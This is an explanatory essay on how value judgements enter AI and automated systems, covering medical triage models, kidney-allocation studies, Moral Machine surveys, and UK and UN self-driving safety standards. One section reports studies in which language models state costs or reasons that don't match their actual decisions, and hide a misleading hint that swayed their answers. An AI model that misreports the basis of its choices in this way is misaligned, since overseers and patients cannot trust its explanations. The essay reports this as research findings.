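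This kind of rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. No improvement in health can make up for a difference in age. The rule resembles the infinite penalty in ACAS X, except that the engineers chose that penalty on purpose. A weighted sum like ValuePrism's represents such a rule poorly, because with any finite weight on age, a large enough difference in health could outweigh a difference in age.

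When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the scenarios, while the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or "both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference. A hospital that used such a model would get a firm recommendation in cases where many people think neither patient has the better claim.

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more decisions from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a simple list of yes-or-no questions fitted to the same data, reached 78%. For a task this narrow, a hospital could therefore, without losing accuracy, use a rule that patients can read.

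With the coin-flip option included, the fine-tuned models learned roughly how often people hesitate, but not which cases make them hesitate. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had made a decision, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen to flip.

Three of the researchers later got a very different result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), where people and twelve models chose which of two patients should get a kidney. One patient's drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet may have contributed to their kidney disease. The models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually chose at random and called it unfair to allocate kidneys based on behaviour.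 Giving the models more time to reason made them assign more blame and, if anything, choose at random more often.

Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgement and consequence, but it need not be an inconsistency. A doctor can think that a smoker is responsible for smoking and still refuse to ration care by blame. It is harder to explain why models that rarely flipped a coin in the earlier study did so routinely in the later one. The later study included newer models, and its scenarios made it explicit that one patient gets the treatment because of the other's behaviour, which draws attention to blame. In the earlier study, alcohol was one entry in a list and could be read as a medical fact. A measured preference for lighter drinkers may therefore not hold when the same choice is described differently.

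### Steering a model towards chosen values

If a model's default values are hard to predict, a hospital could tell it which values to apply. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) tested this on emergency scenarios whose options reflect six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to care for a patient already in treatment, moral desert (how deserving a patient is) and utilitarianism (doing the most good overall). In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are worse, and without further instructions the model chose to treat the thief first. When told to give high importance to moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first, citing that person's "moral merit".

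The researchers counted a choice as correct if it was the one closest to the target value. Without instructions about values, four general-purpose models scored about 50%, which is what a model gets if it makes the same choice whether the target is high or low. With instructions, they scored between 66% and 75% on average, though Llama 3.1, the weakest, didn't improve on avoiding risk. Kaleido, a model built by other researchers to judge which values an action supports, scored up to 83% but only 50% on fairness.

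A hospital can state a ratio of harms more precisely than an attribute such as fairness, and can more easily check whether a model applies it. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues told newer models how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, then calculated the ratio implied by the models' decisions. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely. Claude Fable 5 adjusted its decisions in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the stated ratio was extreme.

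Telling a model how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral can help it catch more emergencies. In an earlier test by other researchers, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only about 48% of emergencies. Yamin and colleagues could not test the service itself, so they tested GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly used. Giving this model a ratio of five or ten to one raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly half, without causing more unnecessary referrals. Many of the missed emergencies may therefore have resulted from too high a threshold for referral rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

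Steering worked less well on older models in a harder task. When Yamin and colleagues stated penalties for a diagnosis task in which the model could also defer, GPT-5's decisions moved away from the requested penalties in 12.5% of the settings with extensive reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Giving a model the correct probability of disease also changed the penalties implied by its decisions, although the researchers meant to correct only its estimate. A hospital that separates estimates from values on paper, as Jeffrey recommended, therefore can't assume that a language model keeps them separate.

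The people who write a model's instructions can use them to revise its value judgements, but no one else can. An insurer can instruct the model to refer fewer patients as easily as a patients' group can instruct it to refer more.

### Whether written reasons reveal the values behind a choice

Language models usually explain their recommendations, but the explanations can mislead, so reading them may not replace inferring weights from dozens of choices. In ValuePrism, the explanations were fairly balanced, mentioning on average 86% of the principles at stake, with both sides of the dilemma counting equally. Yet the recommendation was nearly always the same, so a reader who saw both sides represented might wrongly conclude that the model could easily have recommended the other option.

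Asking a model for its priorities is an unreliable way to learn them. In the diagnosis study by Yamin and colleagues, the costs that models stated did not match their decisions well. The table shows how many of each model's decisions fit its stated costs, and how many fit the costs that the researchers inferred from its behaviour.

| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it stated | Decisions that fit the inferred costs |
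|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred costs have an advantage in predicting these decisions, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. But the costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning matched fewer than a third of the decisions, which is worse than choosing at random among the three possible actions. The models' stated costs for a miss were generally higher, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. A hospital that relied on the stated costs would therefore believe its system was more cautious than it was.

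Other researchers have tested whether the reasons a model gives affect its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each step in a model's explanation, they removed the corresponding information from the question and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models, most of them smaller. Removing a medical concept the model had cited changed the answer in 23% of cases.

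These figures probably exaggerate how often the stated reasons are irrelevant. If a patient has three clear signs of appendicitis, a good doctor would still diagnose it if any one of them were missing, even though all three were real reasons. Easy questions also tend to contain more evidence than is needed, which may explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones.

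Adding a misleading hint avoids this difficulty. When Afolabi and colleagues told the models that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time, although it had clearly influenced their answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore recommends separate scores for whether the stated reasons caused an answer and whether they are correct and complete.

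These experiments test medical reasoning rather than values, because exam questions have right answers. The same approach works for values if researchers change what is at stake in a case and check whether the recommendation changes. Chandak and colleagues reversed the sentences about values in their dilemmas, and 23% of the decisions of the three models they tested changed, so the models were responding to more than the medical details. A patient can try a simple version of this test. If a chatbot recommends an operation "because you value your independence", the patient can start a new conversation, describe the opposite priority and see whether the chatbot still recommends it.

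## Surveys, consultations and legal standards for acceptable harm

A patient can check whether a chatbot responds to their own priorities, but a car's braking rule affects everyone nearby, including people who never chose to ride in it. One person's priorities can't settle such a rule, so researchers and governments have asked many people how automated cars should treat those in danger and how safe the cars should be before they are allowed on the road.

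### The Moral Machine

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* explains that in each scenario, an automated car's brakes have failed and the respondent must choose which of two groups the car will kill. For example, staying on course might kill the pedestrians on a crossing, while swerving would kill the car's passengers.

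Across scenarios, the website varies the groups' size and their members' age, sex, fitness and social status. Some groups include pets, and some pedestrians are crossing against the light. This variation lets the researchers estimate the effect of each feature. If people spare a group more often when its members are young, and the other features balance out on average, the researchers can infer a preference for sparing the young.

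*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reports that the data cover 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories. Each respondent saw 13 scenarios, but many skipped some, and the paper analyses only the answers of the 51,122 people who completed all 13.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published the main results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* lists the three strongest preferences, which held across cultures: to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

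The strength of these preferences varied between countries, which Awad and colleagues sorted into clusters they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. In poorer countries with weaker institutions, respondents were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A carmaker that followed local opinion would therefore need different priorities for Japan and Brazil.

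### Objections to the survey and its authors' replies

Many critics find the dilemmas unrealistic. In the Moral Machine, it is certain who will die and the car can't slow down, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe classified Elaine Herzberg sometimes as a vehicle and sometimes as a bicycle. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* argues that such debates encourage problematic expectations of automated cars. It also describes a survey that offered a more ordinary option, in which the car stays in its lane and makes an emergency stop. Respondents preferred this whether or not it led to the best outcome.

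Three of the Moral Machine's researchers, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, replied in 2019 that the dilemmas are simplified versions of a real problem. Cars that pass between trucks and cyclists, as in the earlier example, may never face a choice between two deaths, but over millions of journeys their lane position affects who is injured. This is a good reason to ask the public how cars should distribute risk, but a weaker reason to rely on the Moral Machine's answers, since someone who would save a child from certain death might not want cars to pass a little closer to every older cyclist.

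The forced choice also prevents people from saying that potential victims should be treated equally, which is a common opinion. Bigman and Gray found in 2020 that most people chose equal treatment when it was an option, even for features such as age that had affected answers in the Moral Machine. The kidney study described above had a similar result when participants could choose to flip a coin.

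Another objection is that respondents were self-selected, and most were young, male and college-educated. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was not representative, but found that age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to the answers. This gives some reassurance that having too many men, for example, did not distort the results much, but it can't show how people who would never visit such a website would have answered.

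Answers also depend on whose perspective respondents take. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark, with more than 12,000 decisions. Taking the passenger's perspective made people more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, and taking the pedestrian's perspective had the opposite effect. A survey designer can therefore shift the result by choosing which perspective respondents are asked to take.

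The deepest objection is that a majority's preference doesn't make a policy right (the is–ought gap again). Awad and colleagues argued that officials should know when a rule conflicts with a strong public preference, so that they can explain it. They did not propose that governments adopt whatever most people chose. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares dilemmas in virtual reality with written ones, similarly treats the findings of such research as material for debate and initial numbers for formal models, but not as a blueprint for cars.

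### The German rule against weighing victims by personal features

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry had already rejected one of the three strongest preferences of the Moral Machine's respondents, the preference for sparing the young. Its rules prohibit cars from distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Like the respondents, the commission put human life above animal life. It was more cautious than they were about favouring the larger group. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

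The commission consisted of experts and did not claim to represent public opinion. It based its reasoning on the equal dignity of every person, which German constitutional law protects. If everyone has an equal claim to protection, a preference for protecting the young does not become more acceptable because millions of people share it.

The rule still needs interpretation. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to die in the same collision, so software that predicted injuries accurately would use age. If it minimised expected injuries, it would often give the older person more protection, the opposite of what the Moral Machine's respondents wanted. Read strictly, the rule prohibits this too, because the car would be distinguishing by age. Geisslinger's planner complies with the strict reading by leaving age out of its harm estimates, but as a result it underestimates the danger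 to older people.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The survey and the German rule leave open how much risk is acceptable overall. British safety law has long used a general test for this, which requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed when part of a mine roadway collapsed.

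The word "grossly" favours safety. Suppose a machine guard costs £200,000 and would prevent harm valued at £100,000. The guard would fail a simple cost-benefit test, but the employer has to install it if the regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit. Both the multiplier and the money value of an injury are value judgements.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to software that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. A missed defect can make a pressure vessel leak or burst. Some of the researchers work for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. They compare three methods. In the first, an inspector checks every image at a cost of £350 each, and they assume the inspector makes no mistakes. In the second, an image classifier works alone. In the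 third, a hybrid, an inspector checks an image only if the classifier reports one of the two more serious defects. The table shows the expected cost per image in pounds, including repairs and failures.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Classifier alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 350 | 93 | 44 |
| Crack | 1,350 | 3,156 | 3,441 |
| Porosity (gas pockets) | 850 | 2,424 | 2,283 |
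| Lack of penetration (weld too shallow) | 3,350 | 4,502 | 4,825 |

Using the inspector is cheapest for welds with any of the three defects, because the classifier sometimes passes defective welds. In a test on 246 images, it passed nine of the 169 that showed defects. The hybrid method is cheapest for sound welds. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid method is also cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. The base rate matters here, as it did for the tuberculosis test.

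The result also depends on the cost of a failure, which averages £97,500 for the worst defect under the paper's assumptions. If all the failure costs doubled, the hybrid method would be best only when more than about 92% of welds are sound. A company that leaves injuries out of its failure costs, or puts a low value on them, will therefore find it easier to justify replacing its inspectors.

Di Francesco and colleagues also calculate when a company may stop testing the classifier. For 100 images of welds with a lack of penetration, further testing is worth at most £5,107, because better knowledge of the error rates could change which method is cheapest. They treat the risk as ALARP when further testing would cost more than its benefit. This is more lenient than the traditional test, which requires spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If that threshold were three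 times the benefit, the limit would be about £15,300, although a regulator might not multiply the part of the benefit that is saved money rather than prevented harm.

### Three human benchmarks

A regulator can instead compare the machine with a human. If a company's cars already drive better than people, this benchmark alone does not require a cheap software change that would prevent a further injury, but ALARP does.

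Everything then depends on which human. In their joint report of 2022, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three possibilities. The cars could have to:

1. match the safety of someone who drives competently and carefully
2. match the safety of someone who never causes a crash through their own fault
3. be safer overall than the average driver

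The choice of test can decide whether a fleet passes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that average drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, and drivers who are always sober, attentive and skilled have 60. A driver who never caused a crash might still have 40, because other people would sometimes hit them. A fleet with 70 crashes over the same distance would be safer than average drivers but would fail the other two tests.

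All the respondents to the Law Commissions' consultation agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed over the options for a standard. The commissions recommended that the government publish one. The government then proposed "competent and careful" as the standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

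The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 put the phrase into law as "careful and competent". The minister must prepare a statement of safety principles, which guides decisions on whether a vehicle may drive itself on British roads. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Act left the government to decide how far above the human level to aim.

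### Who answered, and what they said

The department called for evidence in the summer of 2025 and received 80 responses, only 15 of them from individuals. Its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers among the organisations, but no disability groups. This was a serious gap, because several respondents worried that cars would fail to recognise wheelchair users or people who move in unusual ways.

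Some respondents thought the "careful and competent" standard was too low. They argued that it would allow as many deaths as occur now, was too lenient for machines that don't get distracted, and might lose public support. Others considered it realistic, or warned that a higher standard would raise costs, slow deployment and discourage investment. One worried that a higher standard might produce cars that other drivers find too cautious.

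The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops that the department commissioned to hear from the public. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. The 84 participants heard from an expert, looked at casualty figures, and discussed scenarios and kinds of evidence.

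| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Support for the benchmark nearly doubled, but the discussions show that participants accepted it only once they understood the organisers' graph, which placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one. Without this explanation, opinions differed greatly. One person in Stirling thought half of drivers were careful and competent, while others there wanted a standard equal to the top 5%. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought most drivers met the standard, whereas most participants who drove thought the majority did.

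The 72.6% is therefore good evidence that these people would accept a standard clearly above average driving, but poor evidence that they would accept any particular definition a regulator might later give to the wording. The researchers also caution that the sample is not nationally representative.

Participants agreed more about who should apply the standard. They wanted government to set it, with independent checks, and nobody suggested leaving it to the companies. When asked which kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes.

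### The draft principles and the cost of delay

In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles. Cars should, for example, obey traffic law, respond to hazards, behave predictably, and interact safely with emergency services and vulnerable road users. The draft sets the standard at that of careful and competent human drivers, and gives several reasons for not setting it higher.

The department argues that the standard already exceeds average driving, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It found no measurable definition of a higher standard, and many behaviours that respondents listed under "higher" also appeared under "careful and competent". A higher standard would also add British requirements to those of the planned UN regulation. Developers would need longer to meet them, which would delay any reduction in deaths.

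The argument from delay is sound in principle, but its strength depends on numbers that the consultation doesn't give. Suppose a certain kind of traffic causes 100 deaths a year. Cars that meet the lower standard would cut this to 60 and could start now, while cars that meet a higher one would cut it to 40 but start in three years. The lower standard would lead to fewer total deaths for the first nine years, and the higher standard would after that. If the higher standard took only one extra year to meet, it would lead to fewer total deaths after three years.

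This example assumes that cars approved under the lower standard never improve. The case for starting early is stronger if they improve every year anyway, and weaker if companies have little reason to exceed the minimum. One workshop participant expected companies to put great effort into the cars at first and let quality decline later.

The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, mainly because early fleets would be too small to prove they had met it. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 200 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower. The department also notes that risk varies between types of road and that local collision records are not always reliable.

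The draft therefore describes behaviour instead. Before approval, examiners can test whether a car anticipates hazards or gives cyclists room, and workshop participants also thought about good driving in this way. The department assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will together be as safe as such drivers. That assumption may fail for a fleet that shares the same software, because one flaw can affect thousands of cars, while a human driver's weakness affects only one. Examiners will miss the flaw if they don't test the situation that reveals it.

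Lightwood (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would submit the final principles for approval in 2027, subject to the responses. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle rules voted for the first global regulation on fully automated driving. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in a 1958 agreement objected within six months. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that it would take effect in about a month.

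Objections on that scale seem unlikely. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the agreement's 62 parties voted, all in favour. The United States, China and Canada are not parties to that agreement, but they supported identical rules under another one, which does not oblige countries to accept each other's approvals.

The regulation requires automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on company safety management, a structured argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road than on tests with a pass mark. Under proposed guidance, the comparison with a human driver is a general concept, and manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply it, with no one method presumed better (GlobalAutoRegs'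 *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

This flexibility lets regulators assess very different designs, but it also lets two manufacturers use different reference drivers and both claim to meet the standard. An approval authority can reject a weak argument, but the company writes the first version of the benchmark, which is close to what the workshop participants wanted to avoid. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

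### How a fleet-wide standard distributes risk

An automated fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous for some people. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists over a given distance, and an automated fleet injures 20 and 45 over the same distance. The total falls from 100 to 65, but people outside the vehicles are worse off. The total doesn't show whether the cars minimised overall risk or favoured their passengers, as some of Geisslinger's simulated planners did.

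Britain's sixth draft principle is that cars should improve safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Of the 59 respondents who answered the question in 2025, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness. The word "disproportionate" implies that some increase might be acceptable, but the draft doesn't specify how much. In the example, a regulator could object to the five extra injuries, or decide that 40 fewer injuries to occupants outweigh them.

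The regulator also has to define the groups. Suppose injuries to pedestrians fall from 40 to 20, while injuries to wheelchair users among them rise from two to four. Figures for all pedestrians would show only an improvement, and even in separate figures, such a small rise could be due to chance. Tests of whether cars recognise wheelchair users would reveal the problem sooner than injury statistics.

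Waymo's American figures, which the department cites, suggest that all groups of road users can benefit at once. Over 56.7 million miles, the company reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. These results come from one company on American roads, and they don't settle whether risk is shared fairly, because the comparison takes today's risks as the baseline. If cyclists already face more danger than they should, halving everyone's risk leaves them with the same disproportionate share.

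### What public answers can justify

Surveys and consultations are a good way to find considerations that experts have missed. People in Norfolk, for example, mentioned farm machinery, single-track lanes and lost internet connections. Open questions are particularly useful for finding such considerations. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analyses free-text answers from 4,860 British and 1,890 American respondents, many of whom did not share developers' assumptions about how the technology should fit in with other road users.

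The public's answers can also supply a number once someone has defended the premise that the public's preferences should count. A ratio of harms for a car's brakes affects everyone on the road, so there is a stronger case for setting it by road users' average view than by an engineer's. That case is weaker if people answer without knowing the facts. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people are killed or seriously injured on British roads in a year, and the average guess was less than half the true figure. Workshops can correct such errors, but the organisers then influence the answers through what they choose to explain.

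A majority vote can't justify every distribution of harm. If 80% of people travel by car and vote for cars that protect occupants at pedestrians' expense, their vote gives the other 20% no reason to accept the danger. The German commission's rule protects people from this kind of majority. Some ethicists favour a "hybrid" method, which *Goodness behind a wheel* describes as combining lay people's intuitions with expert judgement. This method can filter out preferences based on prejudice or error, but only if the experts state their reasons, because their own values may be no more widely shared than the preferences they reject.

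More specific questions would also make the answers more useful. The workshops established that people want cars to be better than average drivers, which almost nobody disputes. They did not cover how many years of delay people would accept for a further reduction in deaths, although the government's choice of standard depends on this. Nor did they cover how much extra risk to cyclists would be acceptable if passengers became much safer, and the meaning of "disproportionate" depends on that.

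## Methods for disclosing and revising value judgements

Even if the British workshops had agreed on exactly how much extra risk to cyclists is acceptable, someone would still have had to put that number into the cars, and cyclists would have needed a way to check it and get it changed if it proved wrong. Researchers and regulators have proposed several methods for disclosing and revising such judgements. Most come from medicine, and there is little evidence so far about how well they work.

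### Labels for the values in a model

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (NEJM AI, 2026), by a group led by Isaac Kohane, proposed that medical AI products should carry "Values In the Model" labels, similar to the nutrition labels on food. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, the labels would reveal each tool's priorities, which might be saving money, patients' autonomy or aggressive treatment.

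The labels would cover two classes of values. Allocative values concern resources and business models. For example, a system tuned for a hospital that earns money from each scan might recommend a scan for back pain, while an insurer's system might recommend waiting. Individual-care values concern the patient, such as how much weight the system gives to a longer life compared with fewer side effects. Developers would disclose whether they had built the system to favour a particular side. Testers would fill in the rest of the label by giving the system standard cases in which values conflict and comparing its choices with those of patients, clinicians and insurers.

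According to Basu, Kohane's group concluded that no existing organisation combines the expertise in AI, medicine and ethics needed to maintain the labels. Funding could also be a problem. The same project held a conference in September 2025 to develop a way of testing the values of medical AI, and Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir among its supporters. An organisation that rates such companies' products would need rules to protect it from their influence, or other sources of income.

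Basu's pilot study produced some of the first measurements that could go on a label, but it did not test whether seeing a label changes doctors' or patients' decisions.

### Testing a label against behaviour

A nutrition-style label may not predict what a language model will recommend, because the recommendation, unlike a food's sugar content, can change with the patient, the wording of the case and the role in the model's instructions. In Basu's study, GPT-5.2 rated its default recommendation 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in a heart case and 3 in a cancer case, so a label showing the average of 3.5 would match neither. Basu concludes that labels would have to be specific to each field of medicine, but the study had only one case per field, so the difference could come from the patients rather than the specialties.

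Testers have to observe the model's choices rather than ask about its values, because models can acknowledge a patient's preferences without following them. The tests should use dilemmas like those of Chandak and colleagues, in which every option has a drawback. If one option both respected the patient's wishes and did the most good, nearly every model would choose it, and testers would learn nothing about the models' priorities.

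They also need many cases. If a model's answers favour the patient's wishes in 35 of 50 cases, or 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. With 500 cases, it is about four points.

Testers should test the product as the hospital will run it, including any instructions that patients don't see, and repeat the test after each update. They should keep some cases secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on published ones. Test cases may still differ from real patients in ways that matter, so the hospital also needs a log of the model's actual recommendations to compare with the label.

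### Ethics assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted such cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. The argument's main claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, which the paper defines as nobody affected being able to reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The supporting claims concern benefits, unjustified harm, human autonomy and the fair distribution of all three.

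They illustrate the method with an imaginary robo-taxi service at a city railway station. One claim is that the service does not cause unjustified harm to pedestrians. For the hazard of a taxi failing to notice someone in the dark, the support could look like this:

1. The operator has correctly identified the kind of harm, which is physical injury.
2. Track tests and road data show how likely it is.
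3. Crash data show how severe the injuries would be at the taxis' usual speeds.
4. The operator will monitor the hazard for as long as the service runs.

The remaining risk then goes into a table beside the benefits for each group. Porter and colleagues rule out any arrangement in which a group bears risk and gets nothing in return. If pedestrians benefit only slightly, the operator has to increase their benefits or compensate them. Finally, specialists and affected people, or their representatives, discuss and adjust the distribution until they can all endorse it without unpalatable compromises. For example, residents might accept the service if the council publishes air-quality data.

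This structure helps critics identify which part they dispute. A pedestrian could accept the operator's estimate of one injury per million trips and still argue that more convenient travel doesn't justify that risk. An assurance case for Uber's test cars would have needed a claim about people who cross away from crosswalks, and a reviewer could have asked for evidence to support it.

The robo-taxi is imaginary, so it can't show whether a company and local residents would agree, or whether the process would prevent injuries. Porter and colleagues also leave open how to measure psychological harm and how much remaining risk is tolerable. They warn that the parties with "the deepest pockets" might dominate the discussion. A company that writes its own case can also select favourable evidence, so outsiders need access to the data behind it.

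### Decision support that raises trade-offs

*Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* argues that the way hospital software presents information affects doctors' decisions, so designers can't stay out of value judgements just by leaving the final decision to the doctor, as they often try to do. It cites an experiment in which most physicians preferred surgery to radiation when they read that 90% of patients survive surgery, but only half did when they read the same fact stated as 10% dying. Some doctors also resist recommendations they are free to dismiss, because they want to keep a sense of control, and sometimes choose a less safe treatment as a result.

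The article proposes "value-aware" software that discusses trade-offs with the doctor. For example, before invasive monitoring, it could point out that the additional information comes with a risk of infection, and ask how the patient or family would weigh the two. The people involved would then make the judgement.

The article is conceptual and reports no trial of such software. The experiment on surgery supports the article's account of the problem more than its proposed solution, since value-aware software would also have to choose its words and which trade-offs to mention. A trial could give doctors the same cases with either survival or death figures and measure whether the software narrows the gap between their choices. It should also measure how long this takes, because intensive care doctors are often in a hurry.

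### Settings chosen by hospitals and patients

The PREDICT programme described earlier lets a clinical team choose an alert threshold from a table of likely results. Differences in either patients or people's values could justify different thresholds in different hospitals. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI's Defining Issue*, David Rhew, Microsoft's global chief medical officer, warns that models trained in one place don't reliably work in another without adjustment. Harvard Magazine reports Kohane's view that developers can and should tune models to differences in values. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect data on how people make these decisions.

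A hospital that lowers a cutoff should record why. If it does so because more of its patients are ill, as in the tuberculosis example, it may be applying the old value judgement more accurately. If it does so because its staff consider a missed case worse than they used to, it is changing the judgement itself.

PREDICT shows that clinicians can make such a choice, but neither it nor the large hospital-alert trials described earlier show that patients do better with a locally chosen threshold than with the manufacturer's.

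Patients can also set their own weights. In the ovarian cancer example, the harm was set at 80 for a missed cancer and 5 for needless surgery, giving a threshold of 6%. A woman who hopes to have children might put the harm of needless surgery at 20, which would raise her threshold to 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. If her estimated risk is 12%, the default weights favour surgery but her own do not.

*Toward a Value-Based Therapy Recommendation Model* combines treatments from the guidelines of NICE, the body that advises England's health service, with research papers on patients' values. A search for breast cancer and 29 values found 2,487 different papers. Such papers can suggest what to ask a patient about, but she still has to say how much each value matters to her, and her answer may depend on whether the question is worded in terms of survival or death. Asking patients to weigh their values is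 also no help when a patient is unconscious or when two patients need the same kidney.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI products. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specified changes when the FDA first authorises the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a version from December 2024.

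A plan describes the intended changes, the methods and criteria for testing them, and their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows its plan can make the changes without applying again. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer may not make it under the plan. The guidance consists of recommendations, but selling a device that departs from its authorised plan can break the law.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and the share of real events it detects stays within a set margin of the original figure.

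The margin by which updated software may detect fewer events than the original contains a value judgement. Suppose the original catches 90% of 200 real events and gives 1,000 false alarms. If the new version catches 87% and gives 600 false alarms, it misses six more events but gives 400 fewer false alarms. Anyone who prefers the new version treats a miss as at most about 67 times as bad as a false alarm. Comparing each version with the original prevents small losses from accumulating. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, three updates that each lost three percentage points would lower the share caught from 90% to 81%.

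A plan can probably cover a change of threshold, but none of the FDA's six examples is a threshold change alone. The 2024 version of the guidance, which Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces, lists changes in measured performance among those that may be suitable. It also allows different changes at different hospitals if the plan describes the local conditions that justify them. However, the manufacturer should aim to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and moving a threshold usually makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. The manufacturer would therefore have to state in advance how large an increase in one kind of error it would accept to reduce the other. It would also have to keep the device within its authorised use, so a plan for software that monitors intensive care patients could not simply extend it to screening healthy people.

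The plan belongs to the manufacturer. If the FDA has authorised a device with an adjustable threshold, a hospital that changes the threshold within the permitted range is probably using the device rather than modifying it, so the hospital would not need a plan.

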